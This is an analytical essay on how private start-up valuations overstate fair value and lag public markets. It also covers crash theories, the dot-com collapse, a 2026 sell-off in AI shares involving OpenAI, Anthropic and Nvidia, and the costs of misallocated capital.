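Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) found that the headline valuations of 135 unicorns were 48% above fair value on average, and 14 were more than 100% above. At fair value, 65 of the companies were not unicorns. An earlier version of the paper, with a slightly higher average, put the overstatement at 5% to 250%, with a median of 37% (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017). Uber's was only 12%, because its newest investors had few special rights. In the 2019 paper, 15% of companies guaranteed their newest investors a minimum return in a stock market listing, 24% let them veto a listing at a lower price, and 30% put them ahead of every other shareholder.

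These estimates depend on assumptions about what happens when a company is sold or listed. If investors never blocked a listing that hurt them, the median overstatement fell from 37% to 27%. The lowest estimate, 23%, assumed that common shareholders always got to choose between a sale and a listing, which the researchers considered unrealistic. Changing the assumed volatility made little difference. A more basic assumption is that the newest investors paid the right price for their shares. If they overpaid out of enthusiasm, the company was worth even less than the method implies.

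There is some evidence that a more overstated valuation is a sign of a struggling company. By August 2017, 44 of the companies had been sold, gone public or closed. The valuations of the worst-performing fifth had been overstated by 79% on average, compared with 43% for the best-performing fifth. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that struggling companies have to offer investors more generous terms.

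In October 2014, for example, the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46, which gave its 388 million shares a headline value of $6 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated the company's fair value at $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the new money. The 2014 investors had been guaranteed at least $18.56 a share in a listing, so Square gave them extra shares worth $93 million, at the expense of the other owners. Many employees had options to buy common shares at $9.11. Based on the $15.46 price, each option would have seemed to be worth about $6.35, but the researchers estimated its value at $2.85.

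### How funds value the same company

Mutual funds and venture funds that own private shares have to report a value for them, called a mark. Under accounting rules, the mark is an estimate of what the shares would fetch in an orderly sale, which leaves a lot to judgment.

Suppose a company raised money at a $10 billion valuation when its annual revenue was $500 million, or 20 times revenue. A year later its revenue is $650 million, but listed competitors' valuations have fallen 40% relative to their revenue. One fund still uses the $10 billion valuation because the company hasn't raised money since. Another lowers the ratio by the same 40%, to 12 times revenue, and values the company at $7.8 billion, and an auditor could accept either figure.

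The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that mutual funds were giving different values to Uber shares on the same date. Funds also tend to ignore differences between share classes. Gornall and Strebulaev found that the fund company John Hancock valued its common and preferred shares in DraftKings, a betting company, at the same price, although they estimated that the preferred shares were worth 35% more.

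Vikas Agarwal and four colleagues found in *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* that funds changed the values they assigned to private companies about once every two and a half quarters on average. These values jumped when a company held its next funding round. An investor who guessed that a good round was coming could therefore buy into the fund at the old price and profit at the expense of its existing investors.

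Raising their next fund also gives venture managers a reason to keep valuations high. Indraneel Chakraborty and Michael Ewens found that managers put off writing down failing companies until after they had raised new money. Gregory Brown, Oleg Gredil and Steven Kaplan found that some poor performers inflated their reported returns while seeking money, but mostly failed to raise another fund. Investors seem to have recognized the inflation. The best performers probably understated their values, perhaps to be safe.

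Updating valuations slowly also makes private companies look less risky. Suppose a share's true value suddenly falls from $100 to $50, and a fund closes 40% of the remaining gap each quarter. Over the next four quarters it reports $80, $68, about $61 and about $56. If true values move at random, this gradual adjustment halves the volatility that the fund's investors see. A pension fund that relies on the reported figures may therefore invest more in private technology companies than it would if it saw the real swings.

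### How companies postpone a lower price

Managers have good reasons to avoid a down round, a funding round at a lower share price than the last one. Employees' options may become worthless. Earlier investors often have contracts that give them extra shares if the price falls, which further reduces the percentage of the company that founders and staff own. Customers and recruits may also see a down round as a sign of failure.

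The company can keep the price up by offering new investors better protection. Suppose the company that will sell for $40 billion, $4 billion or nothing had waited a year before raising the $2 billion, and its best possible outcome had shrunk to $30 billion. Its expected value would now be $11.3 billion. With the ordinary protection, 10% of the company would bring new investors only $1.67 billion on average, so they would refuse to pay $2 billion for it. But if the company promised them one and a half times their money back, they would receive $3 billion in either of the two better outcomes, or $2 billion on average. They would then pay $2 billion for the 10%, and the headline valuation would still be $20 billion. They would even accept 8%, because they would take the promised $3 billion instead of their share of the sale. The headline valuation would then rise to $25 billion, although the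 company's expected value had fallen by 23%.

In August 2008, after several failed launches and during the financial crisis, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back in a sale, ahead of all other shareholders. Its headline valuation rose 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that its fair value had fallen by 67%. They do not accuse SpaceX of trying to mislead anyone, since a company may have no other way to raise money in a crisis.

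A company can also take a bridge loan, usually from existing investors, that converts into shares at the next round at a discount of perhaps 20%. Because the share price depends on that later round, the loan doesn't set a new valuation when it is made.

Managers can also cut spending to put off the next funding round. A company with $600 million in cash that spends $50 million a month more than it earns has to raise money within a year. If it cuts the gap to $20 million, it can wait two and a half years. Cutting spending is often good management, so it is weak evidence that the managers are avoiding a lower price.

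Finally, a struggling company may sell itself to a larger one, or let a larger one hire its staff and license its technology. Inflection AI, a model developer, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff and agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection continued as a smaller business and did not announce a new valuation.

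### What happened after 2021

Technology shares peaked in November 2021, and the Nasdaq fell 36% by late December 2022. Private companies had raised record sums at high prices during 2021, so the following two years are a good test of how quickly private prices follow public ones. Three of the best-known start-ups got a new price between 8 and 22 months after the Nasdaq's peak.

| Company | Price in 2021 | Next price set by investors | Fall | Months after the Nasdaq peak |
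|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna (payments) | $45.6 billion | $6.7 billion, July 2022 | 85% | 8 |
| Stripe (payments) | $95 billion | $50 billion, March 2023 | 47% | 16 |
| Instacart (grocery delivery) | $39 billion | About $10 billion, September 2023 | About 75% | 22 |

When each company got a new valuation depended on when it needed new investors. Klarna was losing money and had to raise more of it. Stripe needed cash mainly to pay taxes on shares it had given employees years before. Instacart got its new price when it went public, by which time the Nasdaq had regained more than half of its loss.

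Insiders and buyers of second-hand shares recognised the fall in value sooner. American start-ups commission appraisals of their common shares for tax reasons, and Instacart cut its appraisal to $24 billion in March 2022, a year and a half before it listed. In early 2023, the typical share on Forge, a marketplace for private shares, was selling for roughly half its last-round price.

Funds' valuations of their holdings moved more slowly. An index of American venture funds compiled by Cambridge Associates, an investment consultancy, fell by about a fifth in 2022, when the Nasdaq fell by a third. In 2023 it fell a little further while the Nasdaq rose by more than 40%. Part of the difference could be real, because young companies that depend on outside money suffer more when interest rates stay high, but delays in updating valuations would produce the same pattern.

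The three companies in the table are famous partly because they eventually got a new price. Other companies had enough cash from 2021 to avoid a new price for longer, so the delays in the table probably understate the typical delay.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading model developers have raised money far more often than most start-ups, and at a higher price each time.

| Date | Company | Money raised | Valuation including new money |
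|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (listing) | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

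These headline figures probably overstate value too. In Gornall and Strebulaev's sample, the valuations of the ten most valuable unicorns were overstated by 23% on average. If the same were true of OpenAI in March 2026, its fair value would have been about $690 billion. The actual overstatement could be larger or smaller, depending on the rights its investors received.

Infrequent pricing can also leave a valuation too low. Anthropic's February funding round valued it at $380 billion, and by May investors were willing to value it at $900 billion, not counting the money they would invest. Its official valuation did not change in between, so anyone who sold at the February price in April received less than half of what the shares would soon sell for.

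Anthropic's listing tested its last private valuation within six months. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Excluding this new money, the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price was about $1.38 trillion, roughly 43% more than the $965 billion valuation in May. Even at their November low, slightly below the offer price, the shares cost about 40% more than in May.

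Anthropic's run-rate revenue also grew during those months, from $47 billion in early May to about $81 billion at the end of October, so the ratio of its valuation to that revenue fell from about 20 to about 18. Public investors therefore paid only slightly less per dollar of revenue than private investors had, although the market was much worse. This is evidence against the view that Anthropic's private price was badly inflated, though public investors may be wrong too.

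Before the listing, estimates of Anthropic's value changed a lot within a few weeks. Parekh described talk of about $2 trillion, then $1.5 trillion, then about $1 trillion, before the company set a range of up to $1.4 trillion. The official figure was $965 billion throughout.

OpenAI's fundraising that autumn shows how a private price can resist a fall even when the company is looking for buyers. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money. Some investors objected, and in October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). By the end of that month some investors had reduced their commitments, and OpenAI cut its target to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By early December it had secured about $11 billion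 and extended the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

OpenAI's asking price had fallen 11%, to $1.25 trillion. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reported that Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, and the Nasdaq 17.9%. Nvidia had its own leadership scandal, so the Nasdaq is the fairer comparison. But OpenAI's reduced price would still be 47% above its March valuation, so officially the company has never lost value. On a stock exchange, the price falls until buyers take every share on offer, whereas OpenAI kept its price the same and found buyers for fewer shares.

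Existing investors have a reason to support a high price. Suppose a fund owns 5% of a company that is raising money at $1.25 trillion, and the fund thinks this is 20% too high. If it buys another $500 million of shares at that price, it loses about $83 million by its own estimate. If the round took place at the price it considers fair, it would have to cut the reported value of its existing stake by more than $10 billion. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, Faisal reported. OpenAI was also negotiating for computing capacity in the United Arab Emirates, whose investors were leading the round. An investor who gains from a related deal may accept a price that others would refuse.

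Secondary sales, in which existing shareholders sell to new ones, could provide a price between funding rounds. But a company that organizes such a sale, as OpenAI did for its staff in October 2025, chooses the price and the buyers, so the sale resembles another funding round. Independent sales are smaller and usually involve common shares, which are worth less than the preferred shares they are compared with. In 2016 the marketplace EquityZen offered common shares in Wish, an online shop, at 20.6% below the price that recent investors had paid. The two prices were not directly comparable, because those investors held preferred shares. If someone had bought Wish for $750 million, the recent investors would have got their money back and the common shareholders would have got nothing.

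### Does rare pricing protect long projects?

Defenders of private ownership argue that infrequent pricing is useful because building an AI model or a rocket takes years, and a daily share price may push managers to abandon good projects during a passing panic. The recovery of some start-ups that were highly valued in 2021 gives this some support. Klarna, valued at $6.7 billion in 2022, listed in September 2025 at about $15 billion, and Stripe was back at $91.5 billion within two years of its down round. Some of the fall in 2022 was probably an overreaction, though Klarna remained far below its 2021 valuation and Instacart had listed at a quarter of its 2021 valuation.

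Evidence also suggests that listing changes how companies behave. Shai Bernstein compared companies that went public with others that planned to but withdrew when the Nasdaq fell. After listing, companies produced patents that were cited less, and their leading inventors were more likely to leave. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that private companies invested more than similar listed ones and responded more strongly to new opportunities.

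Neither study isolates the effect of frequent pricing from other differences between public and private companies. Listing also lets inventors sell their shares and leave, and many private companies in the second study were run by their few owners and had no outside investors to impress.

A falling share price takes no money directly from a company, listed or private, but it does harm when the company has to raise money, pay staff in shares or reassure lenders. At those times, a private company faces investors who know that conditions are bad. SpaceX got through 2008 because investors were willing to fund it on expensive terms. They knew about the crisis despite the flattering headline valuation, because they had negotiated the terms behind it.

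An outdated price mostly hurts people who did not negotiate it. New employees may accept shares in place of salary at a price that insiders no longer believe. Savers may overpay for a mutual fund that holds the shares, and anyone who leaves the fund before the markdown passes the loss to those who stay. Venture funds cause less of this harm because their investors commit money for about ten years and rarely trade. Publishing an independent appraisal every quarter would protect outsiders without exposing the company to daily trading.

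Among AI companies, this delay should be longest at start-ups that need little cash. OpenAI and Anthropic need so much money for computing that they return to investors every few months, and each time investors can dispute the price. But Lovable, a Swedish start-up whose software builds apps from written descriptions, raised $330 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $6.6 billion. A commentary in Fortune pointed out that investors who want ten times their money would need someone to value the company at $66 billion. If Lovable spent $10 million a month more than it earned, the money from that round alone would last until the autumn of 2028, and no investor would have to reprice the company before then.

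## Gradual decline or sudden fall: the dot-com crash and the AI sell-off of 2026

A listed share gets a new price every few seconds while the market is open, but that price can be too high for years and then fall to a sensible level within weeks. A "slow" correction can mean that the overpricing lasts a long time or that the price takes a long time to fall, and one can happen without the other.

On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The Nasdaq Composite index was then at about 1,300. If, for illustration, that was the right level and the right level then rose 8% a year, it would have been about 1,670 by March 2000, when the index peaked at 5,049, three times as high. The index fell back to the assumed right level in early April 2001. By this measure it was overvalued for about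 52 months, rising for the first 39 and falling for the last 13. It lost 34% in the first five weeks after the peak.

### Falls without news

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6%, and no event that day seems important enough to explain the loss. Romer (1992), in *Rational Asset Price Movements Without News*, suggested that such a fall can happen without outside news or irrational investors, because trading itself can reveal what other investors know, or how little they know.

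In his first model, investors are unsure how good other people's information is. The example below follows that idea with invented figures.

1. Investors think there is a 90% chance that a company's big shareholders have researched it thoroughly, in which case a share is worth $100. Otherwise the big shareholders have merely copied one another, and a share is worth $60. The price is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60, or $96.
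2. A pension fund that needs cash sells a large block of shares. Its reason has nothing to do with the company.
3. If the big shareholders know the company well, they will usually buy the block gladly, and the price will drop sharply only 10% of the time. If they know little, they will hesitate, and it will drop sharply 80% of the time.
4. The price drops sharply. The chance that the big shareholders are well informed is now 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08), or 53%.
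5. The share is therefore worth 0.53 × 100 + 0.47 × 60, or about $81.

The price has fallen 15%, although nobody has learned anything new about the company's business. If the price had barely moved when the pension fund sold, investors would have become more confident and valued the share at $99. In this example, the share gains $3 five times out of six and loses $15 the other time.

Romer's second model relies on small trading costs. Suppose a thousand investors have each noticed a faint sign of trouble, such as a customer using a product less. Each sign would lower a sensible estimate of the share's value by 1%, but trading costs 2%, so nobody sells. When a few do sell, the rest realize that others had doubts too, and the price can suddenly fall a long way.

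Both models explain sudden movements better than they explain crashes, because trading could just as well reveal that a share is too cheap. Romer suggested them as a possible explanation for the October 1987 crash. Investors whom Robert Shiller surveyed just after that crash said they had thought more about the price falls themselves than about any news story, which loosely fits the idea. But people who sell because prices are falling may be panicking rather than drawing careful conclusions.

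### Pessimists who come into view when prices fall

Hong and Stein (2003), in *Differences of Opinion, Rational Arbitrage and Market Crashes*, explained why hidden information tends to come out when prices are falling. Their model has two groups of investors, each with part of the relevant information. Neither group can sell short, so investors with bad news stay out of the market. Rational traders set the price and have to guess what the absent group knows.

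Suppose a share's true value is the average of the two groups' estimates. The keen group's estimate is $120. The doubtful group's is above $60, but nobody else knows by how much. If the price is $100 and the doubtful group isn't buying, its estimate must be between $60 and $100, or $80 on average. The traders then value the share at (120 + 80)/2 = $100, the same as the price.

Now the keen group gets bad news and lowers its estimate to $90. The price falls to $80. The doubtful group is still not buying at that price, so its estimate must be between $60 and $80, or $70 on average, and the average of $90 and $70 is $80. The table assumes that the doubtful group's real estimate was $62 all along.

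| Keen group's estimate | What others can infer about the doubtful group's estimate | Price | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $60 to $100 | $100 | $91.00 |
| $90 | $60 to $80 | $80 | $76.00 |
| $75 | $60 to $70 | $70 | $68.50 |

The price fell by $20. The keen group's first piece of bad news accounted for $15 of that, half of the $30 cut in its estimate. The other $5 came from old information that the doubtful group had kept to itself. If the doubtful group's estimate had been $85, it would have started buying when the price fell past $85. Everyone would then have known its estimate, and the price would have settled at $87.50. A lack of buyers in a falling market is therefore bad news, because it shows that the doubtful group's estimate is below the current price.

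Good news has no such effect. A $15 rise in the keen group's estimate would have raised the price by $7.50, while a $15 drop would have lowered it by $10. Large falls should therefore be more common than large rises, and Hong and Stein predict that the difference is greatest after heavy trading, which is a sign of disagreement. Joseph Chen, Hong and Stein tested this in 2001 and found that a share was more prone to sharp falls if its trading volume had recently been unusually high, or if its price had risen a lot over the previous three years. Many AI shares meet both conditions.

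A more direct test uses an SEC experiment. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, the agency announced a program in 2004 that temporarily removed some limits on short selling for a third of the largest American companies. Xiaohu Deng, Lei Gao and Jeong-Bon Kim found that these companies' shares became less likely to crash. This supports a link between short-selling limits and crashes, but they attribute the drop in crash risk to managers hiding less bad news and investing more carefully once short sellers could act more freely, which is not Hong and Stein's mechanism.

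Hong and Stein's model can apply even to Nvidia, whose shares are easy to borrow, because many investors are not allowed to sell short. About 70% of American mutual funds had rules against it when Hong and Stein wrote. But hedge funds face no such rule, so a large company's price should already reflect at least some pessimism. The model also doesn't imply that shares are too expensive on average. If the doubtful group's estimate had been $98 instead of $62, which was just as likely, $100 would have been too low a price.

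### Bad news that travels slowly

Other evidence suggests that some bad news reaches prices gradually. Suppose a share's value drops from $100 to $70, and another sixth of investors learn of it each month. If the price falls in proportion to the number who know, it will drop $5 a month for six months, and anyone who notices the first month's fall can profit by selling short.

In "Bad News Travels Slowly" (2000), Harrison Hong, Terence Lim and Jeremy Stein looked for this pattern in American shares from 1980 to 1996.

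1. They ranked shares by their returns over six months, then measured how far the best third outperformed the worst third over the following six months. If news reached prices at once, past returns would tell an investor little.
2. They sorted companies by how many analysts followed them. Large companies attract more analysts, so they first adjusted for size.
3. They compared the results. The gap between past winners and past losers was more than half as large again among companies with few analysts as among those with many. Most of the difference came from the losers, which kept falling.

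"Bad News Travels Slowly" (Hong, Lim and Stein, 2000) suggests that managers make sure investors hear good news, whereas bad news may depend on analysts to spread it. Dozens of analysts follow Nvidia, so bad news about it should affect its share price quickly. A small company that makes cooling equipment for data centers may have one or two analysts, and its price could lag for months.

Prices can also lag when the news concerns a company's customer. Lauren Cohen and Andrea Frazzini showed in 2008 that suppliers' share prices responded late to news about their main customers. Investors who bought suppliers whose customers had just done well and sold short those whose customers had done badly would have earned more than 1.5% a month beyond the normal return. Such delays could matter a great deal in the AI industry, where one company's revenue is often another's cost.

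Wesley Chan's 2003 study helps reconcile the sudden falls with the slow ones. He compared shares that moved sharply after public news with shares that made similar moves without any. Prices tended to keep drifting down for months after bad news, but large moves without news tended to reverse within the next month. Both effects were concentrated in small companies, so they are only a rough guide to companies as large as Nvidia.

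### The dot-com crash in dates and numbers

The Nasdaq peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and reached its low of 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002, a loss of 78% over 31 months. The fall combined several sudden drops with long rallies that could each have been mistaken for a recovery.

| Rally | Index at the start | Index at the end | Gain | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2000 | 3,165 | 4,275 | 35% | Fell 62% by April 2001 |
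| April to May 2001 | 1,639 | 2,314 | 41% | Fell 38% by September 2001 |
| September 2001 to January 2002 | 1,423 | 2,059 | 45% | Fell 46% by October 2002 |

In July 2000 the Nasdaq Composite was only 15% below its March record, which gave investors who had held on through the spring some reason to think they had been right. It did not close above that record until April 2015. The economist Robert Shiller (2014) objects to the word "bubble" partly because it suggests a sudden and permanent collapse, like a soap bubble bursting, which he says history does not generally support.

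Researchers and journalists have proposed several triggers for the crash, but each has a problem.

- **Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve raised its main rate five times between June 1999 and March 2000. The Nasdaq nearly doubled over those months, and it rose on the day of the fifth increase.
- **Cash running out.** On 20 March 2000 the financial weekly *Barron's* calculated that 51 of 207 internet companies would use up their cash within a year. The Nasdaq fell 3.9% that day. By the end of the week it was within 2% of its peak.
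- **The Microsoft case.** On 3 April the Nasdaq fell 7.6% after talks to settle the government's antitrust case against Microsoft collapsed. But it had already lost 9% since the peak.
- **New supply of shares.** Insiders became free to sell as lock-ups ended. But Paul Schultz found in 2008 that internet shares collapsed whether or not their own supply was growing.

The news that preceded the dot-com crash was not much worse than news investors had ignored a year earlier. A 2011 study by John Griffin and three colleagues examined who sold. Institutions such as mutual funds and hedge funds had bought more technology shares than individuals had as prices rose. In March 2000 the institutions sold together, while individuals bought faster than before. The researchers took this as support for the idea that informed investors ride a bubble until something leads them to sell at the same time.

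Their study cannot show that the sellers were right about what the shares were worth. Pástor and Veronesi argued in 2006 that the Nasdaq's level in March 2000 might have been reasonable given what investors knew, because uncertainty about young companies can justify high prices. In their view, prices fell as investors learned that profits would be lower than they had hoped.

### From the October peak to December 2026

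Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq closed at a record 27,599.79 on 6 October 2026. Nvidia was then worth almost $6 trillion. The warning signs were modest. An executive at the Swiss bank UBS noted that fewer companies were driving the rise, and some AI shares had reportedly been falling since August.

| Close on | Nasdaq Composite | Change from the record |
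|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 27,600 | |
| 20 October | 26,425 | −4.3% |
| 20 November | About 22,660 | −17.9% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | −12.6% |
| 3 December | 24,773 | −10.2% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | −12.4% |

The decline was gradual at first. On 14 October the Nasdaq fell 1.9% after a report that inflation had risen, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026), and two days later it fell another 2.1%. Money was moving to other industries rather than leaving the market. On 20 October the Nasdaq was flat while the Dow, which has fewer technology companies, rose 1%. In Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026), a fund strategist described investors "rotating out" of AI shares. CoreWeave was the main exception, losing more than 40% that month.

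November was much worse. In *Economic view*, a newspaper column of 10 November, Labia (2026) described the third sharp fall in technology shares in recent weeks and said he could not tell whether it was the start of a collapse or a false alarm. Croucher reported that the Nasdaq fell 10% in the week of 16 to 20 November, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and that companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in market value. More than half of the week's fall came on the Friday, when the index dropped 5.3% and Nvidia 14%.

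By that Friday, Nvidia had lost 47.5% since its peak on 6 October. Since the start of the year, Oracle had lost 48.1%, CoreWeave 44.8% and Nvidia 32.7% (Baker, 2026, *The AI Bubble*). The more profitable hyperscalers held up better. Over the week, Microsoft and Amazon each lost about 7.5%, Google 10.3% and Meta 12.6%.

Anthropic listed during the sell-off. It sold shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November and reached $115.10. They closed the next day at $88.91, 20% below their first opening price. They dipped below $83 on 24 November, then recovered to $121.04 by 3 December.

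The rest of the market recovered too. KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) reported that the week to 27 November was Wall Street's best in more than a year. But the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). AFP's *Tech firms extend rally as AI trade picks up pace* (2026) reported that the rally in AI shares continued into December. By 3 December the Nasdaq had regained about 43% of its loss.

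That evening the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. The next day, a Friday, the Nasdaq fell 2.4%, Nvidia fell 7.8%, and Oracle fell 9.5% to its lowest price in more than three years. The Nasdaq lost nearly all its gains for the week and closed 0.2% above its level on 27 November.

### Separating the causes

Interest rates cannot explain the whole decline, because long-term rates fell during it. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5.28% on 6 October and 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The company valued earlier at $100 billion (4/0.04) would be worth $107 billion (4/0.0374) if its discount rate fell by 0.26 percentage points, as the bond yield did.

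Instead the Nasdaq fell 12.4%. For the value of the company in the example to fall that much, the gap between its discount rate and its growth rate has to widen from 4 points to 4.57. Since bond yields fell, investors must have demanded a higher reward for risk, lowered their growth forecasts, or both, by a total of about 0.83 points. Nobody can directly observe such a small change in long-run growth, so a fall of this size does not show that anyone learned anything dramatic about AI. Rates did matter on particular days, such as 14 October, and investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate again on 9 December.

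Nvidia's own troubles explain much of its fall in November. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive that month over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation for suspected breaches of export controls. The shares closed at $173.73 the day before he resigned and fell as low as $125 while he was away, according to *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026). On 23 November the board brought him back and the shares rose 30%.

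A Nvidia share that cost about $125 after losing 47.5% must have cost about $238 at its peak, so Nvidia had lost about 27% before Huang resigned. The one-day rise of 30% from $125 took the price to about $163, which reversed most of the loss during his absence but not the earlier loss. This split between the two losses is rough, because other AI shares also rebounded that week and the first reports of the scandal may have lowered the price before he left.

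Politics affected the whole industry. Bomey reported that voters in the midterm elections strongly supported moratoriums on new data centers, and that members of both parties wanted tighter controls on chip exports. Moratoriums should hurt companies that sell chips for new data centers but help companies that already own data centers, which can charge higher rents when they have less competition. CoreWeave's big fall came in October, before the vote, so investors must have had other worries about it.

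The events of 4 December are the best evidence about demand for AI, because companies differed in how much they depended on OpenAI. News that OpenAI's revenue had stalled came out within a day of a report that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late. A weak jobs report also lowered bond yields slightly.

| Company | Change on 4 December | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12.2% | Rents chips to OpenAI |
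| Oracle | −9.5% | Has a $300 billion data center contract with OpenAI |
| AMD, Broadcom | About −8% each | Have agreed to supply chips for OpenAI |
| Nvidia | −7.8% | Investor in OpenAI and supplier of its chips |
| Anthropic | +4.1% | Competitor |

Nvidia fell no further than AMD and Broadcom, although only Nvidia had a problem with its accounts. Companies outside technology were largely unaffected, and more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, Newsday reported that afternoon. Investors therefore seem to have reacted mainly to the news about OpenAI. The neoclouds Nebius and IREN also lost about 11%, so some of the worry extended to companies that rent out chips.

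Prices also adjusted within hours, unlike those of the suppliers in Cohen and Frazzini's study. Investors could easily work out which companies would suffer if OpenAI could not pay. Oracle's contract, as reported when the companies signed it, would cost OpenAI about $60 billion a year for five years, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion.

A technology analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* thought demand had probably shifted from one developer to another rather than collapsed, given Anthropic's healthy growth. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a CNBC source's statement that OpenAI "believes broader trend lines remain strong". If demand has only shifted, AI companies as a group may be worth as much as before, but Oracle and CoreWeave would still have built for the wrong customer.

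The fall in the week of 16 to 20 November is harder to explain by demand, because Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled and had raised its forecast. Romer's theory may explain it, because Anthropic's listing was a very large public test of what investors would pay for AI shares. When the price fell for two days after trading opened, investors who had assumed that others had plenty of money to spend on AI shares learned that buyers at those prices were scarce. The chief market strategist at Nationwide, a financial services company, told Bomey that the listing had become a turning point in sentiment. But the SEC's investigation of Nvidia's accounting became public that Friday, so the fall did not happen without news.

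### A correction or a panic

Baker thinks the fall is a bubble deflating, with "much more to go", and that Huang's affair was the least of Nvidia's problems. He points to Nvidia's financing of its customers and to its sales to Chinese front companies, which it is likely to lose. Several facts support a correction. OpenAI's revenue has stalled, its investors refused its first asking price, and most hyperscalers now spend more cash than their operations bring in. Sceptics had described many of these weaknesses a year earlier, so on this reading prices were late to reflect them.

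The technology analyst Dan Ives called the November fall a "panic driven sell-off", blamed it on the elections, Huang's departure and the Federal Reserve together, and told investors not to sell. Earnings support his view because they did not get worse. Hyperscalers' profits have kept pace with forecasts, and the memory chipmaker Micron has already sold 75% of what it can produce in 2027. But orders placed during a shortage are weaker evidence than profits. The chipmaker Ambarella reported in November that some customers had canceled or delayed orders because memory had become so expensive.

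The size of the fall cannot settle the question. The table shows four earlier falls in the Nasdaq that also went beyond 18%.

| Record high | Total fall | Time to the low | Time from the old record to a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | 30% | Under 3 months | About 4 months |
| March 2000 | 78% | 31 months | 15 years |
| November 2021 | 36% | 13 months | 27 months |
| December 2024 | 24% | Under 4 months | 6 months |

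The Nasdaq's fall in 1998 came in the middle of the dot-com boom, and the index then rose 3.6-fold in 17 months. Someone who took the fall for the end of the bubble would have been right that shares were overpriced but wrong about when they would crash. Likewise, a recovery in 2027 would not prove that AI shares were fairly priced in October 2026.

The two readings may also apply to different companies. Anthropic's shares rose about 54% between 24 November and 4 December, while Oracle's fell to a three-year low. If investors had been panicking and selling everything connected with AI, or had lost faith in the whole industry, both companies' shares would probably have fallen. The difference suggests that by December investors were correcting their views of particular companies, especially those that rely on OpenAI's promises to pay. The November falls were less selective and partly reversed,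 so they look more like a panic.

Lenders' behavior is a useful check because they have less reason than shareholders to get carried away. Baker reports that Oracle's bonds now have "junk-level yields", which investors demand from companies with a substantial risk of default. Suppose such a bond pays 3 percentage points a year more than a government bond, and lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default. The extra interest then covers a yearly default risk of 3/60, or 5%, which is about 23% over five years. Part of the extra interest is a reward for bearing risk, so the default risk lenders actually expect is lower.

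## How capital leaves an overbuilt industry

After share prices fall, money, equipment and workers can still take years to move to better uses (the reallocation delay). In Britain in the 1840s, spending on new railways kept rising for two years after railway shares peaked.

### What misallocated capital costs

Misallocating capital reduces an economy's output. Suppose an economy has $100 billion of capital to divide between a data center company and a hospital group. Each produces yearly output, in billions of dollars, equal to twice the square root of its capital in billions, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. With $50 billion each, they produce a total of $28.3 billion a year. If enthusiasm for AI puts $80 billion into data centers and leaves $20 billion for hospitals, they produce $26.8 billion, about 5% less.

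A gap in returns between industries is a sign that capital is misallocated. The last dollar invested in data centers now adds 11 cents of output a year, while another dollar in hospitals would add 22 cents. Moving capital from data centers to hospitals until the returns match recovers the lost output.

Putting $30 billion of capital in the wrong place loses much less than $30 billion, and the size of the loss depends on how long the capital stays there. At a discount rate of 10%, losing $1.45 billion a year costs $4.6 billion in today's money if the capital moves back after four years, and $14.5 billion if it never does. If only $10 billion were in the wrong place, the loss would be about $0.14 billion a year, a tenth as much for a third of the capital.

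In 2009, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow calculated that China's manufacturers would produce 30% to 50% more from the same capital and labor, and India's 40% to 60% more, if returns were as even across factories as in the United States. But unequal returns can reflect differences in risk or errors in the data as well as misallocated capital. Comparing returns is especially unreliable in a young industry, because a data center under construction earns nothing but may still be a good investment.

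### Why capital stays put

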